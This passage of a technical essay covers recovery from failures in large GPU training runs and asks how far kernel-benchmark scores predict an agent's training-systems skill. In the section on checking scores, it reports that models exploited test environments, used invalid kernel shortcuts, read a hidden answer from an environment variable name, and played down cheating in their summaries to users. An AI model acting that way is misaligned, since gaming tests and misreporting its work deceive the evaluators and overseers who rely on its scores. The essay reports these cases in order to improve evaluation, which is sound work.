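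They therefore changed the training method so that only the data-parallel model copy that lost a GPU restarts, while the other copies continue. The returning copy fetches the current weights from the others and contributes a zero gradient to its first exchange. It then applies the same update as the others, so all the copies match again. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%. Each failure temporarily shrinks the batch, but tests on 256 GPUs showed no significant effect on the final model. NVIDIA's layout of the running example has only two copies, so losing one would halve the speed until it returned.

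### Spare nodes and screening

Wan and colleagues keep spare machines that have already passed tests and loaded the training software. They estimate how often a machine fails per day and keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which comes to 4 spares for 1,024 machines. Using the spares made recovery up to 11 times as fast as resubmitting the entire job.

The same rule gives one spare node for the running example, but a dedicated spare would not be worthwhile. Its 8 GPUs would sit idle for an average of 33 days between failures, or about 6,300 GPU-hours. Without one, the job's 64 GPUs would have to wait 99 hours for a replacement node to waste that much. Sharing a spare with other jobs would make more sense.

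The rule also assumes that machines fail independently. Reflection AI had several power failures that stopped its entire fleet, and spares in the same fleet would not have helped. Lablup's cluster had three spare nodes, but operators often filled the spare slots with nodes they suspected of being slow, which left few healthy spares when another node failed. Three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the training job.

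Screening aims to keep bad machines out of the job. At Reflection AI, each repaired node must pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that puts its GPUs, CPU and links under load. Screening is especially valuable against silent errors, because the same machines tend to cause them repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. But such machines are hard to catch, and at ByteDance, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool found only 70% of them.

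### Evicting, restarting and rolling back

When a job fails, the engineer can evict a machine (remove it from the job), restart on the same machines, or roll back recent changes to the code. ByteRobust tries these in order of cost:

1. If an alert clearly points to one machine, such as a missing GPU, ByteRobust evicts it and restarts the job. Network faults often clear up by themselves, so it waits for repeated alerts before evicting.
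2. If the cause is unclear, it stops the job, tests the GPUs and links, and evicts any machine that fails.
3. If every machine passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts.
4. If the job fails again, it returns to an earlier version of the training code.
5. If that fails too, it runs a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to find the faulty one.

The last step needs only two rounds. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. In the first round, each group has four consecutive machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second, machines are grouped by their remainder after division by 6, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so it is the faulty one.

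Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, evictions based on live alerts resolved 33% of failures, simple restarts resolved 23%, and code rollbacks resolved 9%. Only 1% of failures needed the group tests. With ByteRobust, up to 97% of the time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs was productive.

If a job hangs, ByteRobust may evict a whole pipeline group of eight machines, even though usually only one or two are faulty. Testing the other seven for a day takes 1,344 GPU-hours (56 GPUs for 24 hours), which is only as much as the whole job uses in about 8 minutes. In the running example, though, a pipeline group covers four of the eight nodes, so the engineer would have to narrow down the fault further.

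Gu and colleagues point out that restarting without finding the cause is also risky, since a faulty node can stop the job again. Lablup's system retried failed jobs automatically, about every 11 minutes. Only 4 of 12 series of retries ended with a working job, after 73 attempts in total. Manual recovery succeeded even less often, in 12.5% of cases, but people may have been handling harder failures.

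A restart can also introduce silent errors if the checkpoint leaves something out, as Wen and colleagues showed in tests of resumed jobs.

Kernel knowledge helps with some of these decisions. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, 62 failures came with an illegal memory access error. The training code caused 41 of them and the infrastructure caused 21. A kernel that mishandles variable sequence lengths can produce the same error as a broken memory chip, and someone who writes kernels is more likely to be able to tell which one caused it.

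New kernels can also make a run less reliable. Code rollbacks resolved 11% of incidents in a mixture-of-experts job and 7% in a dense one. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to the many custom optimizations in the first job, including tuned kernels. These optimizations were probably worth the extra failures because they helped raise the job's MFU to 1.58 times its initial level, but a kernel benchmark would measure only the gain in speed.

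### Why ordinary tests miss all this

At Llama 3's failure rate, the expected number of interruptions in an 8-hour test is

64 × 8 / 50,700 ≈ 0.01 on 64 GPUs

1 × 8 / 50,700 ≈ 0.0002 on one GPU

An evaluator would have to run the 64-GPU test about a hundred times to see one interruption. A kernel task runs for minutes or hours on a single GPU, so it is almost never interrupted. To test recovery, evaluators have to cause failures on purpose or replay recorded ones.

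Aljbab and Barrak (2026) note in *FailBench* that MLPerf, the standard set of speed tests for training systems, doesn't inject faults. Their benchmark kills processes during training on eight V100 GPUs and compares recovery methods in 142 combinations of method, way of splitting the work and pattern of failures. No method was best everywhere. For example, keeping a copy of the training state in another worker's memory added between 3.7% and 176% to running time, depending on how the job split its work.

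FailBench tests recovery software, not the judgment of an engineer or agent, but it shows that fault injection can be fairly cheap. Meta did this at a larger scale, injecting about 1,500 failures into jobs on hundreds of GPUs to test a tool that locates faulty servers.

Small tests still miss some problems. Lablup's team hit a storage bottleneck on 60 nodes that had not appeared on two to four nodes. Killing a process also doesn't simulate a slow GPU or a silent error, and FailBench leaves both out. Replaying the logs of a real incident can cover such faults, but it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

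### What AI agents have done

*Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes a set of runbooks that AMD published in March 2026. A runbook is a written procedure for handling incidents, and these give a coding agent such as Claude Code instructions on which logs and measurements to check and how to interpret them. The agent can read a job's records and source code but can't start or cancel jobs.

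In one case, a job on 192 GPUs had slowed by 23% without any error. The agent found that four of the 24 nodes had network problems. A person restarted the job without those nodes, and throughput rose by 30%.

In another case, evicting the nodes would have been a mistake because the fault was in the software that checks whether processes are alive. A job stopped with a message that two processes had crashed. The agent noticed that one of them had logged its own shutdown, which a crashed process couldn't do. It then checked the power use of both nodes and found that their GPUs had been training normally for the whole 15 minutes in which the processes had supposedly been dead.

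The agent also investigated a job that ran 1% slower after every restart from a checkpoint. Each server had about 17 extra active threads, which the restore code had started and never stopped. Patches removed most of the slowdown.

These diagnoses are impressive, and the first and third led to fixes that worked. But Huang and Gu chose five successful cases and give no success rate. They report that several cases took repeated analysis and correction, without saying how much of the correction people did. They advise operators to check the agent's conclusions before taking high-impact action.

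Other systems use a language model for part of the recovery. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads about 500 lines around the first error and decides whether the infrastructure or the code is at fault. The scheduler can then test the suspected part, replace the node and restart the job. *SIGMA* (2025) uses several agents to find faults in live training jobs and treats their diagnosis as an unverified hypothesis. In *AgentX* (2026), an agent runs training experiments for recommendation systems, but fixed rules decide whether to retry a failed experiment. The rules check for infrastructure errors last, because such errors can hide a bug that would make every retry fail.

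No published study appears to measure how often an AI agent gets a failed training run going again. A model's accuracy at identifying why runs fail would not be a substitute, because the job also has to restart, keep running and produce correct results.

Success rates do exist for ordinary automation. Reflection AI recorded 99 failures during a reinforcement-learning run on about 10,500 GPUs, and its recovery system, which the company doesn't describe as an AI agent, resolved 89 of them without human help. During 54 days of Llama 3 training, significant manual work was needed only three times. An agent would therefore help most in the rare cases that fixed rules can't handle, and a fair test would need to include many of them.

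## How much a kernel score should change an estimate of training-systems skill

A new model usually comes with some kind of coding or kernel score, but not with a test of how well it recovers failed training runs. Someone deciding whether to trust it with the 64-GPU job has to combine that score with other evidence. One way to do this is in five steps:

1. Check that the score reflects real speed.
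2. List the tasks the model would have to do.
3. Mark the tasks that the benchmark exercised.
4. Look for direct evidence on the other tasks.
5. Use the kernel score to estimate skill only where direct evidence is missing.

### Checking that the score means real speed

A kernel can get a high score without being fast, for example by returning a stored answer from an earlier call. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes KernelGen 1P, a test in which a model writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. The card lists invalid shortcuts, including doing the calculation on the CPU, faking the benchmark and overfitting to the grading program.

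The roofline gives a quick first check of a kernel's reported time. An H100 needs at least 1.11 milliseconds to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic, and about half that in 8-bit. If a kernel takes 0.2 milliseconds, it must be doing less arithmetic than the task seems to require. This may be legitimate, as in the KernelBench task with a diagonal matrix, but the result still doesn't show that the model can make a large multiplication fast.

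Deliberate cheating is a concern. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it found so many attempts to exploit the test environment or break the rules that it did not consider the result a robust measure of the model's ability. OpenAI suggests that training the model to be more persistent may have contributed. The UK AI Security Institute gave the same model machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. The model often described its strategies as cheating in its reasoning, but played them down or left them out in its summaries for the user. An evaluator should therefore read a kernel's code and time it on new inputs rather than rely on the model's explanation of the speedup.

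The test environment can also reveal answers. In one biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some versions of the model worked out that there was only one because an environment variable's name included "single_true". A kernel benchmark could reveal its hidden input shapes in the same way.

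The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding an optimization on each independent attempt. It would succeed 99.4% of the time with 100 attempts, but only 34% of the time with 8, which is about as many runs as Amazon's agent launched in a typical tuning campaign. A reader should therefore find out how many attempts a kernel score allowed before using it to estimate how the model would do on a cluster.

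### What OpenAI's tests cover

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are a good example for the next three steps because they combine kernel writing with other kinds of research engineering. The company uses them to judge how much a model could speed up AI development. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it performs as well as a good mid-career research engineer.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as strong on KernelGen 1P. Since the test uses OpenAI's own hardware, the model is less likely to have learned the answers from public code. But OpenAI could train its models on similar tasks more easily than anyone else could.

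A second test, NanoGPT, is closer to training work. The agent gets one H100 and has to make a small language model reach a target quality as quickly as possible. It can change the training code and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. If *t*₀ is the original training time and *t* the new one, the score is

(*t*₀ − *t*) / *t*₀

with negative values counted as 0. A score of 50% means the run became twice as fast, and 75% means four times as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times the original speed. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the test doesn't show an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". There is only one GPU, so the agent doesn't have to split the model or deal with a slow rank.

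In one other test, the agent has five hours to improve a small pretrained model on one H100. In another, it competes in data-science contests. The most relevant test for tracing faults is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that originally took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41. If the bugs were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would be about 63% to 88%.

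The table compares the six main tasks of training-systems engineering with the published evidence for GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | Direct evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Finding the bottleneck | NanoGPT, on one GPU |
| Predicting speed | Apparently none, though GPT-5.6 Sol often misjudged memory traffic |
| Planning memory and layout | Apparently none, since Amazon's tests used Claude |
| Moving data between GPUs | Apparently none, though GPT-5.5 solved 28 of 87 multi-GPU tasks at the first attempt |
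| Tracing faults | 32 of 41 research bugs, and 73% of faulty code blocks in DISTDEBUG-BENCH |
| Surviving failures | Apparently none |

Only fault tracing has substantial direct evidence, and even there the match is imperfect. OpenAI doesn't specify how many of the 41 bugs involved several GPUs. In its test, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5% and was less reliable on bugs that had taken people longer to solve. Cluster faults can also take people a long time. Ant Group's engineers needed an average of two to three days for each one before they had an automatic tool.

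### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI used to have a test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, that was much closer to training-systems work. It consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, and some had affected the outcome of large training runs. The model received the code and records from the original runs and had to explain, for example, why a job had become slower or why a training metric looked wrong.

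In April 2026, OpenAI reported how well three models diagnosed its hardest engineering problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, at 5.8%. GPT-5.5 scored lower, even though it solved about half of the research bugs in the other debugging test, led the kernel comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, and led both multi-GPU benchmarks at the first attempt. A manager who relied on those kernel results would have badly overestimated GPT-5.5's ability to diagnose these problems.

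However, OpenAI dropped the test in July, saying that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. This partly explains the low scores, but it probably doesn't explain most of the failures. If half of the 20 problems were impossible, a score of 5.8% overall would be 11.6% on the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex would have solved half of the solvable problems only if just two or three of the 20 were solvable.

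OpenAI replaced OpenAI-Proof Q&A in its suite with KernelGen 1P and NanoGPT. There are no published scores on the Q&A problems for newer models, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much those models have improved on them. The new suite is probably more reliable, but its public descriptions contain less about large training runs. OpenAI could have checked which Q&A problems an engineer could solve with only the model's materials, and kept those.

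### Broader judgments by laboratories

In September, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra was still below the High level. By November, it had decided that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level but the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers this unsurprising and credits OpenAI with admitting it. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High from tests that are only informational.

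Reaching High is better evidence of engineering skill than a kernel score because the definition of High covers a much wider job. It should raise a reader's estimate of a model's skill at tasks like reading unfamiliar training code. But many good research engineers have never kept a large run going through hardware failures, so a model could reach High without that experience.

Staff surveys are another broad measure. When Anthropic surveyed staff about Claude Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 respondents thought that, with three months of work on the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Daily users notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but 18 people are a small sample, and their answers depend on what they use the model for. On training systems, the most useful respondents would be the engineers on call for large runs.

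A laboratory can also compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people would make as much progress as the agent. At smaller budgets, the agent makes more progress than people would. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, each additional 1% of speed costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements to the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, but their expenditure horizons were no more than about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve the record, but their gains disappeared when the final programs were timed again.

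This measure is useful because it includes the cost of experiments, which made up most of the spending in these runs. Experiments would cost more on the 70-billion-parameter job. One 20-second step on 64 GPUs uses about 0.36 GPU-hours, so a 100-step test uses about 36 GPU-hours. An agent that relies on trial and error could look much worse on the larger job, even if its ideas were just as good.

### The case for a strong inference

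General skill in reasoning and coding helps with both kinds of work, so scores on many tests should rise together as models improve. OpenAI's results fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on both research debugging and NanoGPT, and GPT-6 Astra improved on both again. The two multi-GPU kernel benchmarks also produced the same ranking of five models by first-attempt score: GPT-5.5, Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though they used slightly different versions of Gemini. Two random rankings of five models would match only one time in 120.

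An agent may also be able to fill gaps in its knowledge while it works by reading documentation, searching source code and running small tests. An agent that did this well on an unfamiliar chip would have a good chance of doing it with an unfamiliar communication library.

How much a kernel score helps in estimating recovery skill depends on how closely kernel skill and recovery skill are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that both are normally distributed across many models, with a correlation of 0.8. If a model is two standard deviations above average in kernel skill, the best estimate of its recovery skill is 1.6 standard deviations above average, plus or minus 0.6. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimate falls to 1 standard deviation above average, plus or minus 0.87.

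The correlation is also likely to be weaker among the best models than among all models. Much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between weak models, which do badly at everything, and strong ones. If *r* is the correlation among all models and the best ones have only a fraction *u* of the overall spread in kernel skill, the correlation among the best is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

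assuming that the relationship is linear and the remaining uncertainty is the same for all models. With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 1/3, it falls to 0.41. A kernel benchmark could be good at separating old models from new ones but not much help in choosing between two of the latest.

Even a high correlation wouldn't show whether the best model is good enough. GPT-5.5 was among the best models of its time but failed nearly all of OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

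The results also depend on the test used to measure a skill. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's research bugs, but the two scored about the same on DISTDEBUG-BENCH. Because the gap between the same two models differs this much across two debugging tests, a kernel score is unlikely to predict the results of either one precisely.

### The case against: training on kernel rewards

Because scripts can score kernels, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to write them. The model writes many kernels for the same task, and training makes it more likely to use the methods that produced the fast, correct ones. This training can cover thousands of tasks without including a hung collective or a damaged checkpoint.

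In 2025, METR fine-tuned GPT-4o on kernel solutions, an early example of specialized training. Before that, the gap between its kernel score and the stronger o3-mini's was a rough guide to the gap in their general ability. The training nearly closed the gap in kernel scores but probably not the gap in general ability, so the score gap became a much less informative guide.

Some of what a model learns this way may still carry over. It practices reading error messages, measuring the effect of a change and dropping ideas that fail, all of which a training engineer also needs to do. Testing a model on the same set of cluster incidents before and after kernel training would show how much carries over. If kernel scores rose sharply and incident scores hardly changed, the kernel score would be a poor guide to training-systems skill for models trained this way. No such experiment appears to have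 been published.

One possible sign of specialized training on kernels is a kernel score that rises much faster between versions than the model's scores on debugging or long software tasks. Another is a large drop in the kernel score on a new chip, a rare programming language or unusual input shapes. Neither is proof, since skills can improve at different rates without specialized training. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 Thinking on data-science contests but not significantly better at research debugging.

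### Working out the estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these considerations. Suppose "capable" means that a system could keep the 70-billion-parameter job running for a month without an engineer's help. Before seeing a kernel score, the manager thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is capable. That makes the odds 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. After a high score, the new odds are

0.25 × *P*(high score | capable) / *P*(high score | not capable)

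Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of systems skilled at distributed training engineering get a high kernel score. How much a high score should raise the estimate of a system's skill then depends on what share of unskilled systems also get one.

| Incapable systems with a high score | Factor | Chance that the system is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 82% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
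| 90% | 1 | 20% |

In the first row, few incapable systems score well, so a high score is strong evidence. If developers then train most of their models on kernels, the situation moves toward the third row, even if the benchmark stays the same. In that row, the same score raises the estimate by only 3 percentage points.

The manager may not know whether a developer trained its model on kernels. If the manager considers the second and third rows equally likely, the share of incapable systems with a high score is the average of 30% and 75%, or 52.5%. The factor is then 0.9/0.525, or about 1.7, and the estimate becomes 30%.

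A second kernel benchmark usually adds less than the first. Multiplying the two benchmarks' factors is valid only if their results are independent among capable systems and among incapable ones. If they are, two factors of 3 give odds of 2.25 and an estimate of 69%. If nearly every system that passes the first benchmark also passes the second, the second adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 43%.

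Direct evidence has a much larger effect. Suppose the manager also tests the system on injected cluster faults, and 80% of capable systems pass compared with 10% of incapable ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 8. Starting from the third row, it raises the estimate from 23% to 71%. Without the kernel benchmark, a pass would have raised the estimate from 20% to 67%, so a high kernel score adds only 4 percentage points once the system has passed the fault test.

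A low kernel score can also change the estimate. In the second row, 10% of capable systems and 70% of incapable ones score low, so a low score reduces the estimate from 20% to about 3%. However, a system may be able to do the job with existing kernels, as Amazon's agent did. If only 60% of capable systems score well for this reason, a low score reduces the estimate to 12.5%. The manager shouldn't reject a system on its kernel score alone if the job doesn't require new kernels.

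One overall probability can hide an important weakness, so it is better to estimate each task separately. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of handling each of the six tasks, it would handle all six only 53% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because an agent that is good at one task tends to be good at others, but it can't exceed the chance for the weakest task. An engineer can take over that task and leave the rest to the agent, which may work better than having either one do all six.

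### Tests that would fill the gaps

Recorded traces are the easiest to collect. An evaluator could give an agent the timelines of all 64 ranks and ask which GPU is slow, or how much time a certain change would save. Ding and colleagues' CCL-Bench uses traces to compare the performance of training and inference systems, and the same kind of data could be used to test agents. Ten profiled steps would take up about 31 GB at the rate Zhou and colleagues measured, far too much for a model to read in full, so the agent would have to decide which ranks and moments to examine, as an engineer does. But with only a recording, it couldn't check its answer by changing the job.

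Replayed incidents add logs, code and messages from real failures. They use little GPU time, and private incidents are unlikely to be in a model's training data. They mainly require engineers' time to prepare each case, remove clues added by later investigation and confirm the cause. OpenAI's experience shows why engineers also need to check that enough evidence remains. An evaluator could make the test more realistic by releasing information only when the agent asks for it, so that a wrong line of investigation uses up part of the agent's budget.

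Simulators are better for decisions whose effects take weeks to appear. The running example would have about three interruptions during its 110 days, so even a complete real run would give little evidence about an agent's policy for checkpoints and spare nodes. A simulator could repeat those 110 days a thousand times on ordinary CPUs. It can also test layouts for thousands of GPUs, with some loss of accuracy. Its main weakness is that its faults follow rules someone wrote, so an agent could use the formula √(2*CM*) to choose a good checkpoint interval and still be unable to recover a real job.

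Injecting faults on a small cluster tests real actions with real software. Two nodes are enough to include both NVLink and the slower network between nodes. The evaluator could kill a process, fill a disk, reduce one GPU's clock speed, limit a network card, or change a few gradient values to imitate a silent error. If each case takes an hour, 20 cases would use 320 GPU-hours on two nodes (16 GPUs), or 1,280 on all eight nodes of the running example.

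| Test | Most useful for | Main weakness | GPU-hours for 20 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces | Finding bottlenecks and slow ranks | The agent can't test its answer | Almost none |
| Replayed incidents | Tracing faults | Evidence that nobody recorded is missing | Almost none |
| Simulators | Planning layouts, checkpoints and spares | Only the faults that the designer included | Almost none |
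| Injected faults, 2 nodes | Tracing faults and restarting jobs | Misses problems that need more nodes | 320 |
| Injected faults, 8 nodes | The same, with a realistic layout | Misses problems at thousands of GPUs | 1,280 |

The GPU-hours exclude preparation and model fees. The sample of 20 cases is also small, so if an agent solves 14 of them (70%), the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take 80 cases. Running the same 20 cases again would show whether the agent is consistent, but not whether it can handle other kinds of faults.

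Some test runs should contain no faults, so that an agent can't score well by removing a node every time it sees an alert. After a repair, the evaluator should compare the trained model's weights with those from an uninterrupted run, because a job that restarts from a damaged checkpoint may look healthy. Lost training time is a better measure than the number of correct explanations, since a correct diagnosis can still waste a lot of training time if it is slow.

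The agent should also have to beat fixed rules on the same cases. Reflection AI's automatic system resolved 89 of 99 failures (90%) without human help, so an agent that resolved 85% of ordinary failures could be worse than the existing software. An evaluator could run the fixed rules first and give the agent mainly the cases they fail on. At Reflection AI's success rate, finding 20 such cases would take about 200 failures. Injecting 200 one-hour failures on two nodes would use 3,200 GPU-hours, about as much as running the 64-GPU job for two days.
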